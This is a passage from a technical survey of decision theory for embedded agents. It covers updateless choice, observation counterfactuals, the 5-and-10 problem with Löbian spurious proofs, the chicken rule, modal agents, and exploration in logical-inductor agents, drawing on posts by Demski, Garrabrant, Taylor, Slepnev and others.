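Garrabrant chose the definition that gives 1/2, since it seems natural that a response to an observation should not change the chance of receiving that observation. In the Happy Dance problem, this method moves probability between dancing and not dancing without changing the chance of getting money. It gives $450 for dancing and $500 for not dancing, so the agent does not dance.

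### Newcomb's problem with a transparent box

Updating on observations becomes a defect when a predictor decides what the agent will observe. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the large box is transparent, and Omega puts $1,000,000 in it if Omega predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. An updating agent that sees a full box takes both boxes to gain another $1,000. Omega can foresee this, so such an agent rarely sees a full box.

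The best policy is to take one box if the large one is full and both if it is empty. A commenter on Demski's *Coherent Care* writes this policy out as a table. An agent that conditions in Garrabrant's way doesn't find it, because the agent assigns the same probability to the large box being full, whatever it would do on seeing it full. Taking both boxes therefore always looks $1,000 better.

Taking only the full box is like dancing because the agent gives up something after getting the good news. Demski argues that the probabilities of observations and actions do not contain enough information to tell the two problems apart. We can check this by giving both problems the same probabilities. The table below adds what the agent would do if it received the money. In the left column, the agent gets the money regardless of what it would do. In the right column, Omega predicts the agent's response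 with 80% accuracy and hands over the money if it predicts a dance.

| | Money comes regardless | Omega rewards dancers |
|---|---|---|
| Would dance, gets the money | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Would dance, gets nothing | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Would not dance, gets the money | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Would not dance, gets nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Value of being a program that dances | $450 | $720 |
| Value of being a program that does not | $500 | $200 |

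In both columns, the agent gets no money with probability 0.5, money without a dance with probability 0.1, and money with a dance with probability 0.4. Any method that uses only these three probabilities must recommend the same action in both columns. The agent dances in both if it uses the material conditional, which is wrong in the left column, and in neither if it uses Garrabrant's method, which is wrong in the right column.

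Garrabrant saw the difficulty with transparent boxes and suggested a fix. If Omega runs a copy of the agent, the agent can condition on both itself and the copy giving the same response. The copy's response then changes what the real agent is likely to see. Garrabrant found this fix unsatisfying because the agent has to know in advance where all its copies are.

Causal models have the same problem. One reader suggested drawing an arrow from the money to the agent and changing how the agent responds to the money. Demski replied that this matches Garrabrant's method in the Happy Dance problem, so the agent would take both transparent boxes. The reader answered that the result depends on which parts of the model count as under the agent's control. If nothing inside Omega counts, the agent takes both boxes even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. If Omega fully simulates the agent and the simulation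 counts, the agent takes one box even when the boxes are transparent. Demski agreed that this can work, but only once the right parts of the model have been labeled, and the proposal doesn't explain how to label them.

### Observation counterfactuals

Demski's post also describes Garrabrant's later proposal to condition on what the agent's code would do with a given input. Demski calls statements about this observation counterfactuals, and they correspond to "*S*(*o*) = *a*" above. One rule connects them to ordinary events: if the program would dance on receiving the money, and the money comes, then the agent dances.

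These statements are also true or false in worlds without money, so conditioning on one can remove worlds of both kinds. Suppose we condition on the program not dancing. When the money comes regardless, this removes a probability of 0.4 from the worlds with money and 0.4 from those without, leaving 0.1 in each and still an even chance of money. When Omega rewards dancers, conditioning removes 0.4 from the worlds with money but only 0.1 from those without, so the chance of money falls to 0.2. The agent correctly refuses to dance in the first problem and correctly dances in the second.

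The method needs the full four-row table, including what the agent would have done in worlds where it gets nothing. Observing money and dances can't supply those entries, because the two columns look identical from outside. Demski acknowledges that he can't say where an agent's beliefs about this correlation should come from, and that observation counterfactuals are therefore almost as mysterious as a list of probabilities for every policy. But they do narrow down what is missing, because the agent now needs only an account of how its program's outputs correlate with the rest of the world, rather than a separate account of what each policy would bring about.

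Dai suggested a source for these correlations in a comment under *The Happy Dance Problem*. He asked why the new notation was necessary, since in his 2009 proposal he would have written that *S* returns "dance" on the input "money". This is a statement about a program's output, and he had conjectured that an agent with a good theory of logical uncertainty could condition on it like any other logical statement. Part of Omega's computation analyzes *S*, so Dai guessed that the right theory would imply that the result of this analysis correlates with what *S* returns. He asked whether logical induction confirms this.

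On this view, the missing column of the table consists of beliefs about calculations. An agent with a sensible theory of logical uncertainty would infer from Omega's code that the prediction tends to match the agent's own output, and would find no such link when the money comes regardless of what the agent outputs. The agent must also assign a nonzero probability to every output it considers, which becomes a problem when it is nearly certain what it will do.

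### Action-evidential and policy-evidential choice

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends evidential decision theory to an agent that acts and observes many times, in two versions that differ in what the agent conditions on. In the paper's model, a hidden state influences both what the agent observes and what it does, so the agent's actions are evidence about that state. An action-evidential agent predicts its next observation from its history and next action, while a policy-evidential agent uses its history and its whole policy for the rest of its life. The two versions agree when only one action remains.

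Causal decision theory does not divide in this way, because a causal agent treats its future actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same predictions for the next observation as intervening on the next action.

They represent a policy by the set of histories in which every action agrees with it. A history in which *o* never occurs agrees with every possible response to *o*, so conditioning on this set means conditioning on a material conditional. Everitt and colleagues consider whether this could lead an agent to conclude, mistakenly, that it can make rain less likely by planning to do something highly improbable if it rains.

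They answer that most such plans are not time consistent. A policy is time consistent if the agent still calculates that each action in it is best when the time comes to take it. Once it rains, the improbable action will usually be bad, so the agent would not take it and may not plan on it.

Requiring time consistency also gives the right answer in the Happy Dance problem. Once the agent has the money, dancing is worth $900 and not dancing is worth $1,000, so the policy of dancing is not time consistent. But this works by letting the agent's preferences after an observation override the policy it would have chosen beforehand, which is what an updateless agent tries to avoid.

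The drawback appears in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. The predictor guesses whether the agent will take one box or two, and is wrong 1% of the time.

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
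| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Looking and then taking one box is as good as any other policy by the policy-evidential calculation, but it is not time consistent, because an agent that has looked can gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, whatever it saw. Both kinds of agent therefore avoid looking and take one box. Everitt and colleagues say the winning behavior is to take one box and be indifferent to looking, which neither kind achieves.

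The two kinds of agent disagree in a problem about a parasite, which each has a 50% chance of carrying. Seeing a doctor lowers utility by 4 and prevents an illness that would lower it by 10. An agent that skips the doctor meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if it carries the parasite and 1 if it doesn't. Petting the kitten raises utility by 1, but carriers pet it 80% of the time and healthy agents only 20%. Both kinds refuse to pet the kitten because petting would be evidence of the parasite.

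Seeing the doctor is worth −4. Skipping the doctor and not petting has an action-evidential value of −30/7, or about −4.29, so the action-evidential agent sees the doctor. The policy-evidential value is −110/31, or about −3.55, so the policy-evidential agent skips the doctor. Everitt and colleagues explain that this agent treats its policy of not petting a kitten as evidence of good health.

This explanation is about how the agent would respond to a kitten even if none appeared, so it fits an observation counterfactual. The calculation uses a material conditional, and its result depends on an irrelevant detail. An agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten still takes a second action, which has no effect. The calculation counts such a history only if this action also matches the policy, which happens half the time, so it halves the weight of falling ill. If we leave out the action that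 has no effect, skipping the doctor is worth −4.2/0.82, or about −5.12, and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor too.

We get a third figure if we condition on how the program would respond to a kitten. Suppose the parasite affects this response by the same amount whether or not a kitten appears. Then a program that would not pet the kitten has only a 0.2 chance of carrying the parasite, and skipping the doctor is worth −2. This result supports the explanation given by Everitt and colleagues, and it doesn't change if we add or remove idle actions.

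This is still a doubtful reason for the agent to skip the doctor. The agent's response to kittens does not make it healthier, and in the simpler problem without a doctor, Everitt and colleagues count petting as the winning move. Observation counterfactuals specify which fact the agent conditions on, but they do not settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory over whether such a correlation is a reason to act.

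### An agent that knows what it will do

A commenter under *The Happy Dance Problem* objected to the prior, asking why an updateless agent should give dancing a probability of 0.4 when it would presumably never dance. The commenter noted that Demski had made a similar complaint about the smoking lesion, an older problem with the same structure as the one about the parasite. Demski agreed the issue was serious and went through several defenses, answering most of them himself.

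The easiest defense is that a learning agent would come to know its own habits, but an updateless agent keeps its prior, so its picture of itself might stay false. Demski did not find this defense very satisfying, since being badly wrong about oneself seems an especially serious failure for an agent. We could try to build a prior that predicts the agent correctly.

A correct prior does not remove the problem, because more than one prior can be correct. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it will dance if it gets the money. By the formulas above, dancing then appears to be worth about $448 and not dancing about $10, so the agent dances. If it is instead 99% sure that it will not dance, dancing appears to be worth about $9 and not dancing about $497, so it does not dance. In each case, the agent does what it expected to do. Demski calls these two states fixed points.

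The obvious remedy is to choose the best fixed point. The agent gets $450 on average if it expects to dance and does, and $500 if it expects not to dance and doesn't, so it or its designer should pick the second. Demski replied that this concedes the original point. An agent that compares fixed points is using a new kind of counterfactual, because it is asking how the world would differ if it were in one state or the other, and it can't work that out from its probability distribution over actions and outcomes.

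Choosing a fixed point can also give the wrong answer when someone else is predicting the agent. Demski's example uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. There can be several consistent sets of answers, and picking one gives the agent some control over any predictor that consults the same oracle. But if a predictor recomputes the answers in a slightly different way, the agent's choice might not affect the prediction. It is also unclear what a policy is if the oracle's answers are part of what the agent observes.

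A more radical reply is that an agent should not have probabilities for its own actions at all, and that the decision is the process of finding a fixed point. Demski took this possibility seriously but concluded only that the Happy Dance problem is a cautionary tale about how not to define UDT. He said he would change his mind if someone proved that, with self-reference handled properly, the material conditional is equivalent to one of the alternatives, but he conjectured that it isn't. The equal probabilities in the two-column table give his view some support, since they show that the information is missing even when the agent's beliefs about its actions are accurate.

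### Conditionals and counterfactuals

*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (Taylor, 2020) questions whether a decision theory needs facts about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Taylor imagines a robot that learns its source code is *A* and then takes action X. It later simulates *A* and confirms that *A* returns X. If the robot now asks what would have happened had it taken Y, it seems to be asking about a world in which *A* returns Y. That world is impossible because the output of *A* is a mathematical fact.

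Taylor's first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. The robot was uncertain about its action when it chose, so it could consider material conditionals such as "if I take Y, I will get at least this much". Afterwards, it knows that it took X, and every conditional about taking Y is true simply because it did not take Y. Agents with different knowledge can therefore disagree about whether an action was good, which she counts as a weakness.

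Demski objected in the comments that the Happy Dance problem shows that material conditionals are the wrong statements to use. Taylor replied that an agent deciding whether to dance should already have updated on the money. She had in mind timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier theory, in which the agent considers what follows logically from its choice but still updates on observations. Demski granted that this avoids the problem. Once the agent has the money, "if money, dance" and "dance" are the same supposition. But an agent that updates also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, as Taylor acknowledges in her post, so her reply does not help an updateless agent.

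Demski suggested conditioning on "*S*(*o*) = *a*" instead, and added that this comes close to accepting counterfactuals. Taylor disagreed. She compared "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did" with "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else would have". The first is a conditional about what to conclude on learning that Oswald was innocent, while the second is a counterfactual about how history would have gone. She argued that supposing a program has a certain output is like the first.

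Demski answered that a statement expresses a real counterfactual if it can be true or false whether or not its condition holds. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging has landed heads, and the agent is waiting to hear whether Omega will pay. "If tails, the agent pays" is automatically true because the coin did not land tails. The probability of paying given tails is undefined because tails has probability zero. But "the program pays on input tails" can still be true or false. Treating the agent as a function from observations to actions therefore means accepting that there are facts about what it would do on observations it never makes.

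Taylor accepted this when the observation is a logical fact. She said that if the observation comes from the senses, the statement about the program is a logical fact and needs no logical counterfactual. This seems right for an ordinary coin but is less clear for a logical coin, because a program that can compute the digit may recognize a false report about it.

The disagreement is partly about the word "counterfactual". Both sides accept that the program has a definite output on inputs it never receives, and the calculation in the two-column table requires only that. They disagree about what to suppose when an agent that already knows its code considers an output the code does not produce.

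### Source code that depends on the policy

Taylor's second alternative addresses this case. A program determines its policy, so an agent with a different policy must have a different program. If the robot had taken Y on seeing code *A*, its code would have been something other than *A*, perhaps *B*, and it would have seen *B* when it inspected itself. The robot's mistake was to consider a different action while assuming that its code would be the same. Without that assumption, it does not need to imagine an impossible world.

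This view suits updateless choice because the code depends on the whole policy, including responses to observations the agent never makes. It also requires giving up the usual assumption that what an agent sees at a given time depends only on what it did earlier. The code the robot sees depends on how it would act, even though it sees the code before acting. Taylor expects this to make problems harder to analyze and suggests starting with simplified environments.

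Demski asked whether the contradictions had merely moved, since supposing that the robot's code is *B* may conflict with what we know about the programmers who wrote *A*. Taylor replied that in the imagined world the programmers wrote *B*, and something earlier must have been different to make them do so. Tracing this back eventually leads to a difference in initial conditions, random events, physical laws or the agent's location, none of which is logically impossible.

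Demski thought this made the imagined worlds consistent but possibly useless. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which has always given a reward of 10, and going right, which gives 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a program that would go right after the same long history. The most probable world containing such a program might be very different from the real one. For example, going right might give 100 in that world, and the agent would then go right for a reward that doesn't exist in the real world.

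Demski then described how an agent might never learn to go left reliably. Suppose each program in a series has a special exception that makes the *N*th program go right whenever at least *N* turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/*N* of them. Suppose also that one in ten of the worlds that produce such programs offers rewards far above anything in the real world. By about *N* = 10, we would expect the series to include a program from one of these worlds. Whenever the agent has gone left more than about 90% of the time, it would go right if it lived in that world, so it goes right again. Demski noted that he was being loose about how this kind of agent would reason.

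Taylor replied that every account requires us to imagine something odd. If we keep the code fixed, we must imagine a utility-maximizing program picking the worse option. It seems less strange to suppose that the program was not a perfect maximizer, or that it was maximizing something else. Demski found the approach more plausible after this exchange but still expected his objection to succeed. His objection concerns the quality of the resulting decisions, while Taylor's reply mainly shows that keeping the code fixed is stranger, which could be true even if both approaches lead to bad decisions.

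Another commenter suggested a more conservative version, in which the imagined code is exactly like *A* except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one way to carry out her idea. This version keeps the imagined world close to the real one, which would help with Demski's objection. But Taylor had warned that a predictor could punish agents whose code contains such special cases.

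Taylor intended her agent to be updateless about observations but to use everything it has worked out about mathematics, so it can learn by calculation which programs implement which policies. Demski thought a logically updateless agent could not rely on this approach, because there is no reason to expect its prior to contain good beliefs about how source code relates to behavior. The agent would have to discover those connections by reasoning, but it is supposed to choose its policy without using the results.

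## How to value a policy the agent will not follow

An agent compares several policies but follows only one, and the better it understands its own program, the more certain it is which one it will follow. It then has no data on the results of the other policies, and it may not even be able to condition on them. If the agent is certain that it will not take an action *a*, then *P*(*a*) = 0, so the probability of a result *b* given *a* is *P*(*b* and *a*) / *P*(*a*) = 0/0, which is undefined. If its certainty comes from a proof about its own code, then supposing that it takes *a* is a counterlogical, a supposition that a mathematical fact is false.

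*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the 5-and-10 problem to show how badly an agent can misjudge a policy it will not follow. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. It has nothing to observe, so its policy is a single action, and it should obviously take the $10. *5 and 10*, a short LessWrong entry, gives an argument that could lead it to take the $5. The agent knows that it maximizes money, so if it took the $5, then $5 would have to be more than $10. Taking the $5 therefore looks better.

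People also draw strange conclusions when they imagine acting out of character. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may think they would take the $5 only if they were blind. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this does no harm, because the person still takes the $10. The problem arises when an agent takes the $5, knows that it will, and draws strange conclusions about taking the $10.

### A proof that makes itself true

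The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's example has access to its own source code and that of its universe, which pays the agent whichever amount it takes, $5 or $10. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*", where each "if" is a material conditional. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. If a long search finds no such proof, it takes the $10.

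One would expect the search to fail, but Löb's theorem, published in 1955, implies that it succeeds if it is long enough. Let □*P* mean that a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove *P*. The theorem is

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then PA can prove *P*. PA can therefore prove that its proofs of *P* are reliable only when it can prove *P* itself.

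The usual argument relies on a sentence that refers to itself. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) applies the theorem to agents that read each other's code, and uses the sentence "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." For a general *P*, let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then *P*", and assume that PA proves □*P* → *P*.

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. PA can check the proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Combined with Ψ itself, this gives a proof of *P*.
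2. By assumption, *P* is true if it is provable. So if Ψ is provable, *P* is true.
3. This is exactly what Ψ says, and PA can carry out the reasoning, so PA proves Ψ.
4. PA can check that proof too, so it proves that Ψ is provable, and therefore proves *P*.

In the 5-and-10 problem, let *P* be "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". Suppose *P* is provable in PA. The agent finds a proof, takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and a material conditional with a false "if" part is always true. So if *P* is provable, it is true. This argument can be carried out in PA from the agent's source code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves *P*. The agent therefore finds a proof and takes the $5.

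Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and use "spurious counterfactual" for the same kind of error when the agent doesn't rely on proofs. More thinking does not correct the error. The agent never takes the $10, so it never sees that the $10 is worth more, and its choice makes the statement about the $10 true.

Real agents can search only finitely many proofs, but this does not rule out self-fulfilling ones. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Its example is FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit *k*, that its opponent will cooperate. When *k* is large enough, two copies of FairBot each find the proof and cooperate, instead of waiting for each other until both give up and defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion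 in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) reaches a similar result under a weaker assumption about how efficiently the system can check its own proofs. The self-fulfilling proof helps these programs, but in the 5-and-10 problem it costs the agent $5.

### Whether the agent finds the bad proof first

The example depends on how the agent searches. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent that acts only on a proof of one particular statement is hard-coded to look for something arbitrary rather than for the best action. It also suggests a possible confusion between "*P* is provable" and "the agent finds a proof of *P*". Demski and Garrabrant concede part of this, admitting that it is slightly cheating to have their agent take the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. An agent that looks for any proof about the results of its actions, starting with the shortest, takes the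 $10 because the true statements have very short proofs.

Even so, short proofs are not a reliable guide. If we replace the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to analyze, the true statements need longer proofs, while the spurious proof barely grows because it bypasses the universe's workings. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, had considered a related test in which a conditional is "silly" if the shortest way to prove it is to disprove its "if" part. He replied that someone could make the test fail by altering the formal system so that some proofs become longer than others.

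*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly when the bad proof determines the agent's choice. The agent has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that it can use to check whether PA proves any given statement. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible utilities and stores the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this utility". It then takes the action with the highest stored utility.

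Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent stores either the true utility of an action or the first value on that action's list. If PA proves that the agent won't take the action, then PA proves every conditional about taking it, so the agent stops at the first value. In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the list for the $10 starts with 0 and the list for the $5 starts with 5. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would store 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it wouldn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent won't take the $10. If the list for the $10 starts with 10 instead, the agent takes the $10.

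### Uncertainty and substitution

Real agents are never quite certain what they will do, since their hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still make the Löbian argument conditional on facing it. And giving an action a small probability makes its conditional expectation well defined, but not necessarily sensible. In their example, a robot would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a damaged robot to fail in other ways too, so it assigns going right a very low value and always goes left, even if the path on the right is better.

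One could instead ask what would happen if a different program stood in the agent's place. We see that the $10 is better by leaving a gap for the agent in our description of the universe and imagining different ways to fill it. Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent could do the same by proving what each possible program would get, and that this would give correct values when the outcome depends only on the agent's action. But the agent would then need to know in advance where its copies are, as with Garrabrant's fix for transparent boxes, and reasoning about its own output was meant to let it find them by deduction.

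A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that it is no surprise that using a logical "if" fails where we need a counterfactual one. The Happy Dance problem supports this objection to material conditionals. But agents that use conditional probabilities have the same trouble with the 5-and-10 problem.

### Bets that are never settled

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between taking 5 and taking 10. Its utility is a tenth of the amount it takes, so 0.5 or 1. On each day *n*, it compares the inductor's estimates of its expected utility given that it takes 5 and given that it takes 10, and takes whichever amount has the higher estimate. Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors, the agent settles on 5 forever instead of learning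 to take 10.

The construction uses conditional contracts, which are bets that lapse if their condition is false. A trader can build one from ordinary shares. Let *M* be "the agent takes 10" and *H* be "its utility is 1", and suppose the trader wants to bet against *H* given *M* at price *c*. The trader sells one share of "*M* and *H*" and uses the money to buy *c* shares of *M*.

| What happens | Paid on the share sold | Received on the shares bought | Trader's result |
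|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes 10, utility is 1 | 1 | *c* | *c* − 1 |
| Agent takes 10, utility is lower | 0 | *c* | *c* |
| Agent takes 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proceeds of the sale exactly cover the cost of the purchase when the market's probability of *H* given *M* is *c*. If the agent takes 5, the trader breaks even, no matter how absurd the bet was.

Suppose one trader holds most of the market's wealth. It bets that utility will be about 0.5 if the agent takes 5 and about 0 if the agent takes 10. The agent takes 5. The first bet was accurate and the second lapses, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Other traders may disagree about the 10, but they lack the money to move the price, and their bets lapse too. The market still counts as a logical inductor because nobody can make unlimited profits from a mistake that is never tested. If results take more than a day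 to arrive, the trader can make the same bets on a sparser sequence of days.

Garrabrant proved that such a market exists, not that every logical inductor behaves this way. A commenter asked whether the rich trader represents the real difficulty or is a contrived case. The reply was that the dynamics of these markets are hard to analyze, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. The same commenter suggested adding traders who always bet that each action has at least a small probability. These traders would not bankrupt the rich trader, because its bets on the 10 lapse if the agent doesn't take the 10, even if the agent was expected to.

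Another comment describes a fix for this particular problem. If the market must always obey propositional logic and assign probability 1 to everything already proved, then a proof of "if the agent takes 10, its utility is 1" fixes the conditional expectation at the right value. Logical induction is meant for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its actions will lead to and has to generalize from experience.

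One response is to value actions by something other than conditional expectations. Demski later argued against this in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, saying that he can construct bets that guarantee a loss to any agent whose value for an action differs from its expected value conditional on that action. He still worried about Troll Bridge, a test problem in which conditioning leads to a silly choice. The betting argument also doesn't determine how an agent should value an action it never takes, because bets on that action are called off.

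### The chicken rule

Nesov proposed a rule that prevents the agent from proving what it won't do. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) builds it into an agent that works in three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action *a*, take *a* immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility *u* such that PA proves "if I take this action, I get *u*".
3. Take the action with the highest *u*.

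Researchers call the first step the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the rule is never triggered. If PA proved that the agent won't take *a*, the agent would take *a*, and PA would have proved something false.

The rule breaks the Löbian argument. Suppose PA proved "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". PA can also prove from the universe's code that if the agent takes 10, it gets 10. PA would then prove that the agent doesn't take 10, and the rule would make the agent take it and get 10. A proof of the spurious statement would therefore make that statement false, whereas without the rule it would make it true. Slepnev uses the same reasoning to show that his agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

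An earlier version of this agent had no oracle and searched for proofs up to a length limit. Slepnev disliked the limit because it was a "magic constant" that nothing in the universe's code determined. With the oracle, he could say that the agent's choice is optimal in the sense that the agent takes any action PA proves to be best.

Benson-Tilsen shows that an agent of the kind described above cannot avoid something like the chicken rule. The agent's version is to start every action's list with the highest utility that any action could bring. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, the agent would credit that action with that utility, take it or another such action, and contradict PA. Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only search order that guarantees the best available result whatever the actions turn out to be worth.

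The rule's main drawback is that the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen finds this unappealing and says it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. An agent could immediately take any action to which it assigns probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

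Slepnev's agent also fails when PA does not prove any utility value for some action. Slepnev said this often happens in games where the players differ, and he did not claim to have a good solution for those games.

### Provability logic

A later formulation, cousin_it's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017), has no explicit chicken rule. It uses provability logic, a branch of modal logic in which □*X* means "PA proves *X*". One can use this logic to determine the truth of statements that refer to their own provability, as the agent's decision does.

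In the simplest case, the agent acts if and only if PA proves that acting implies the outcome it wants. If *A* is "the agent acts" and *O* is the desired outcome, then

*A* ↔ □(*A* → *O*)

Suppose *O* is the same as *A*. PA proves "*A* implies *A*", so the agent acts. Now suppose *O* is "the agent does not act". The agent then acts only if PA proves that it doesn't, which could happen only if PA were inconsistent. So the agent does not act, and in both cases it gets the outcome it wants.

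With more actions and outcomes, the agent lists every provable statement of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome". It picks the statement with the best outcome, breaking ties by a fixed order, and takes the action in that statement. Slepnev's earlier agent needed only one utility for each action, so it could stop at a bad one.

Demski pointed out in the comments that this still contains a sort of chicken rule. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves that the action leads to the best possible outcome, so the agent wants to take it. Benja Fallenstein added that the agent may still find spurious statements, but only when it gets the best outcome anyway. For example, suppose the agent breaks ties in favor of the $10. PA proves that taking the $10 brings $10, the best outcome, and so proves that the agent takes it. PA then proves that taking the $5 would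 also bring $10. The two actions tie, so the agent takes the $10.

Demski also liked that nobody has to tell this agent where it is in the universe. The agent works out the logical consequences of its action, so it treats any program provably equivalent to its own as a copy.

The modal agent and an agent using the chicken rule both judge an unchosen action by the circumstances in which PA allows the agent to take it, which can be very odd. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against using proof length to pick out genuine counterfactuals. It describes a universe where action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while the other action yields 5. Assuming PA is consistent, action 1 is better.

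Suppose an agent with the chicken rule checks first for a proof that it won't take action 1, then for a proof that it won't take the other action. A Löbian argument shows that PA proves the agent would take action 1 only by playing chicken. This would require PA to prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. But PA could also verify that this proof makes the agent take action 1, so PA would be inconsistent. PA therefore proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", and the agent settles for 5.

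If the agent makes the two checks in the opposite order, it gets 10. An inconsistent PA proves everything, so if PA were inconsistent, the agent would stop at the first check and take the other action. With this order, taking action 1 implies that PA is consistent, and PA can prove that action 1 pays 10. The modal agent depends in the same way on how it breaks ties. The order of two checks that never succeed should not affect what action 1 is worth.

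An agent that reasons in a stronger system, such as PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, gets 10 whichever order it uses. But we can build a similar universe around the consistency of the stronger system. No computer can provide a halting oracle, although provability logic lets us calculate what the modal agent does in problems simple enough to write as formulas.

### Exploration

An agent that cannot prove what its actions lead to can try them. In epsilon exploration (exploration with probability ε), the agent occasionally takes each action regardless of its estimated value. In Garrabrant's version for logical inductors, the agent takes 5 if the market's probability that it takes 5 is below ε, and takes 10 if the market's probability that it takes 10 is below ε. Otherwise, it compares conditional expectations as before.

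This is like the chicken rule with a threshold of ε instead of certainty. The rich trader can no longer make free bets about the 10, because the agent sometimes takes it and the trader then has to pay. Garrabrant says the agent learns to take the 10 in all but at most a fraction ε of cases.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if it could, it could treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and fail to apply what it learned in them to ordinary rounds. Garrabrant's agent therefore explores pseudorandomly, at times the market cannot predict.

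Exploration sometimes makes the agent do things it has good reason to avoid. If ε is one in a thousand and the agent makes a thousand decisions, it can expect to take each bad option about once, including any that are fatal. Exploring less and less often reduces this risk, but exploration has another defect that remains however rarely the agent explores.

### A reward for being predictable

Garrabrant changes the 5-and-10 problem so that the agent also gains from being expected to take the 5. Let *p* be the market's probability that the agent takes 5. Leaving out a scale factor, the agent gets

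amount taken + 100*p*

The agent can read *p* off the market but can't change it by what it does in the present round. If it always takes 5 and the market expects this, it gets 5 + 100 = 105. If it always takes 10, it gets 10 + 0 = 10. More generally, an agent that takes 5 with a known probability *p* gets an average of

5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 10 + 95*p*

so it should take 5 as reliably as it can. Exploration teaches it the opposite. With ε at 1%, the payoffs are:

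| The agent's habit | Payoff when it takes 5 | Payoff when it takes 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 5 in 99% of rounds | 104 | 109 | 104.05 |
| Takes 10 in 99% of rounds | 6 | 11 | 10.95 |

In each row, taking 10 pays 5 more, because the market can't distinguish exploratory rounds from the others and makes the same prediction for all of them. An agent that starts with the habit in the first row finds that its rare 10s pay more, so it takes 10 more often. As the market adjusts, *p* falls, and the agent ends up in the second row, where taking 10 still looks 5 better. The agent's data accurately describe the payoff of an unexpected 10, but the agent is choosing what to do regularly.

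Garrabrant compares this to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. A predictor that could foresee the exploration would remove the difficulty, because it would raise the reward in the rounds when the agent explores by taking 5. The agent would then see a reward of 105 for taking 5 and 10 for taking 10. Garrabrant's second obstacle arises even with such a predictor, when the agent has computed a fact that the predictor doesn't know.

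Exploration also undermines cooperation. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. If the agent begins by cooperating, its random defections surprise the opponent and earn high payoffs, so it learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the candidate's source code. The interviewer may overlook a one-off exploratory theft, but wouldn't hire a candidate who steals as a matter of policy.

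*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn the value of each action from experience. It proves that if such an agent explores every action infinitely often, learns accurate values and increasingly takes the action with the highest value, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. In Garrabrant's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take 10.

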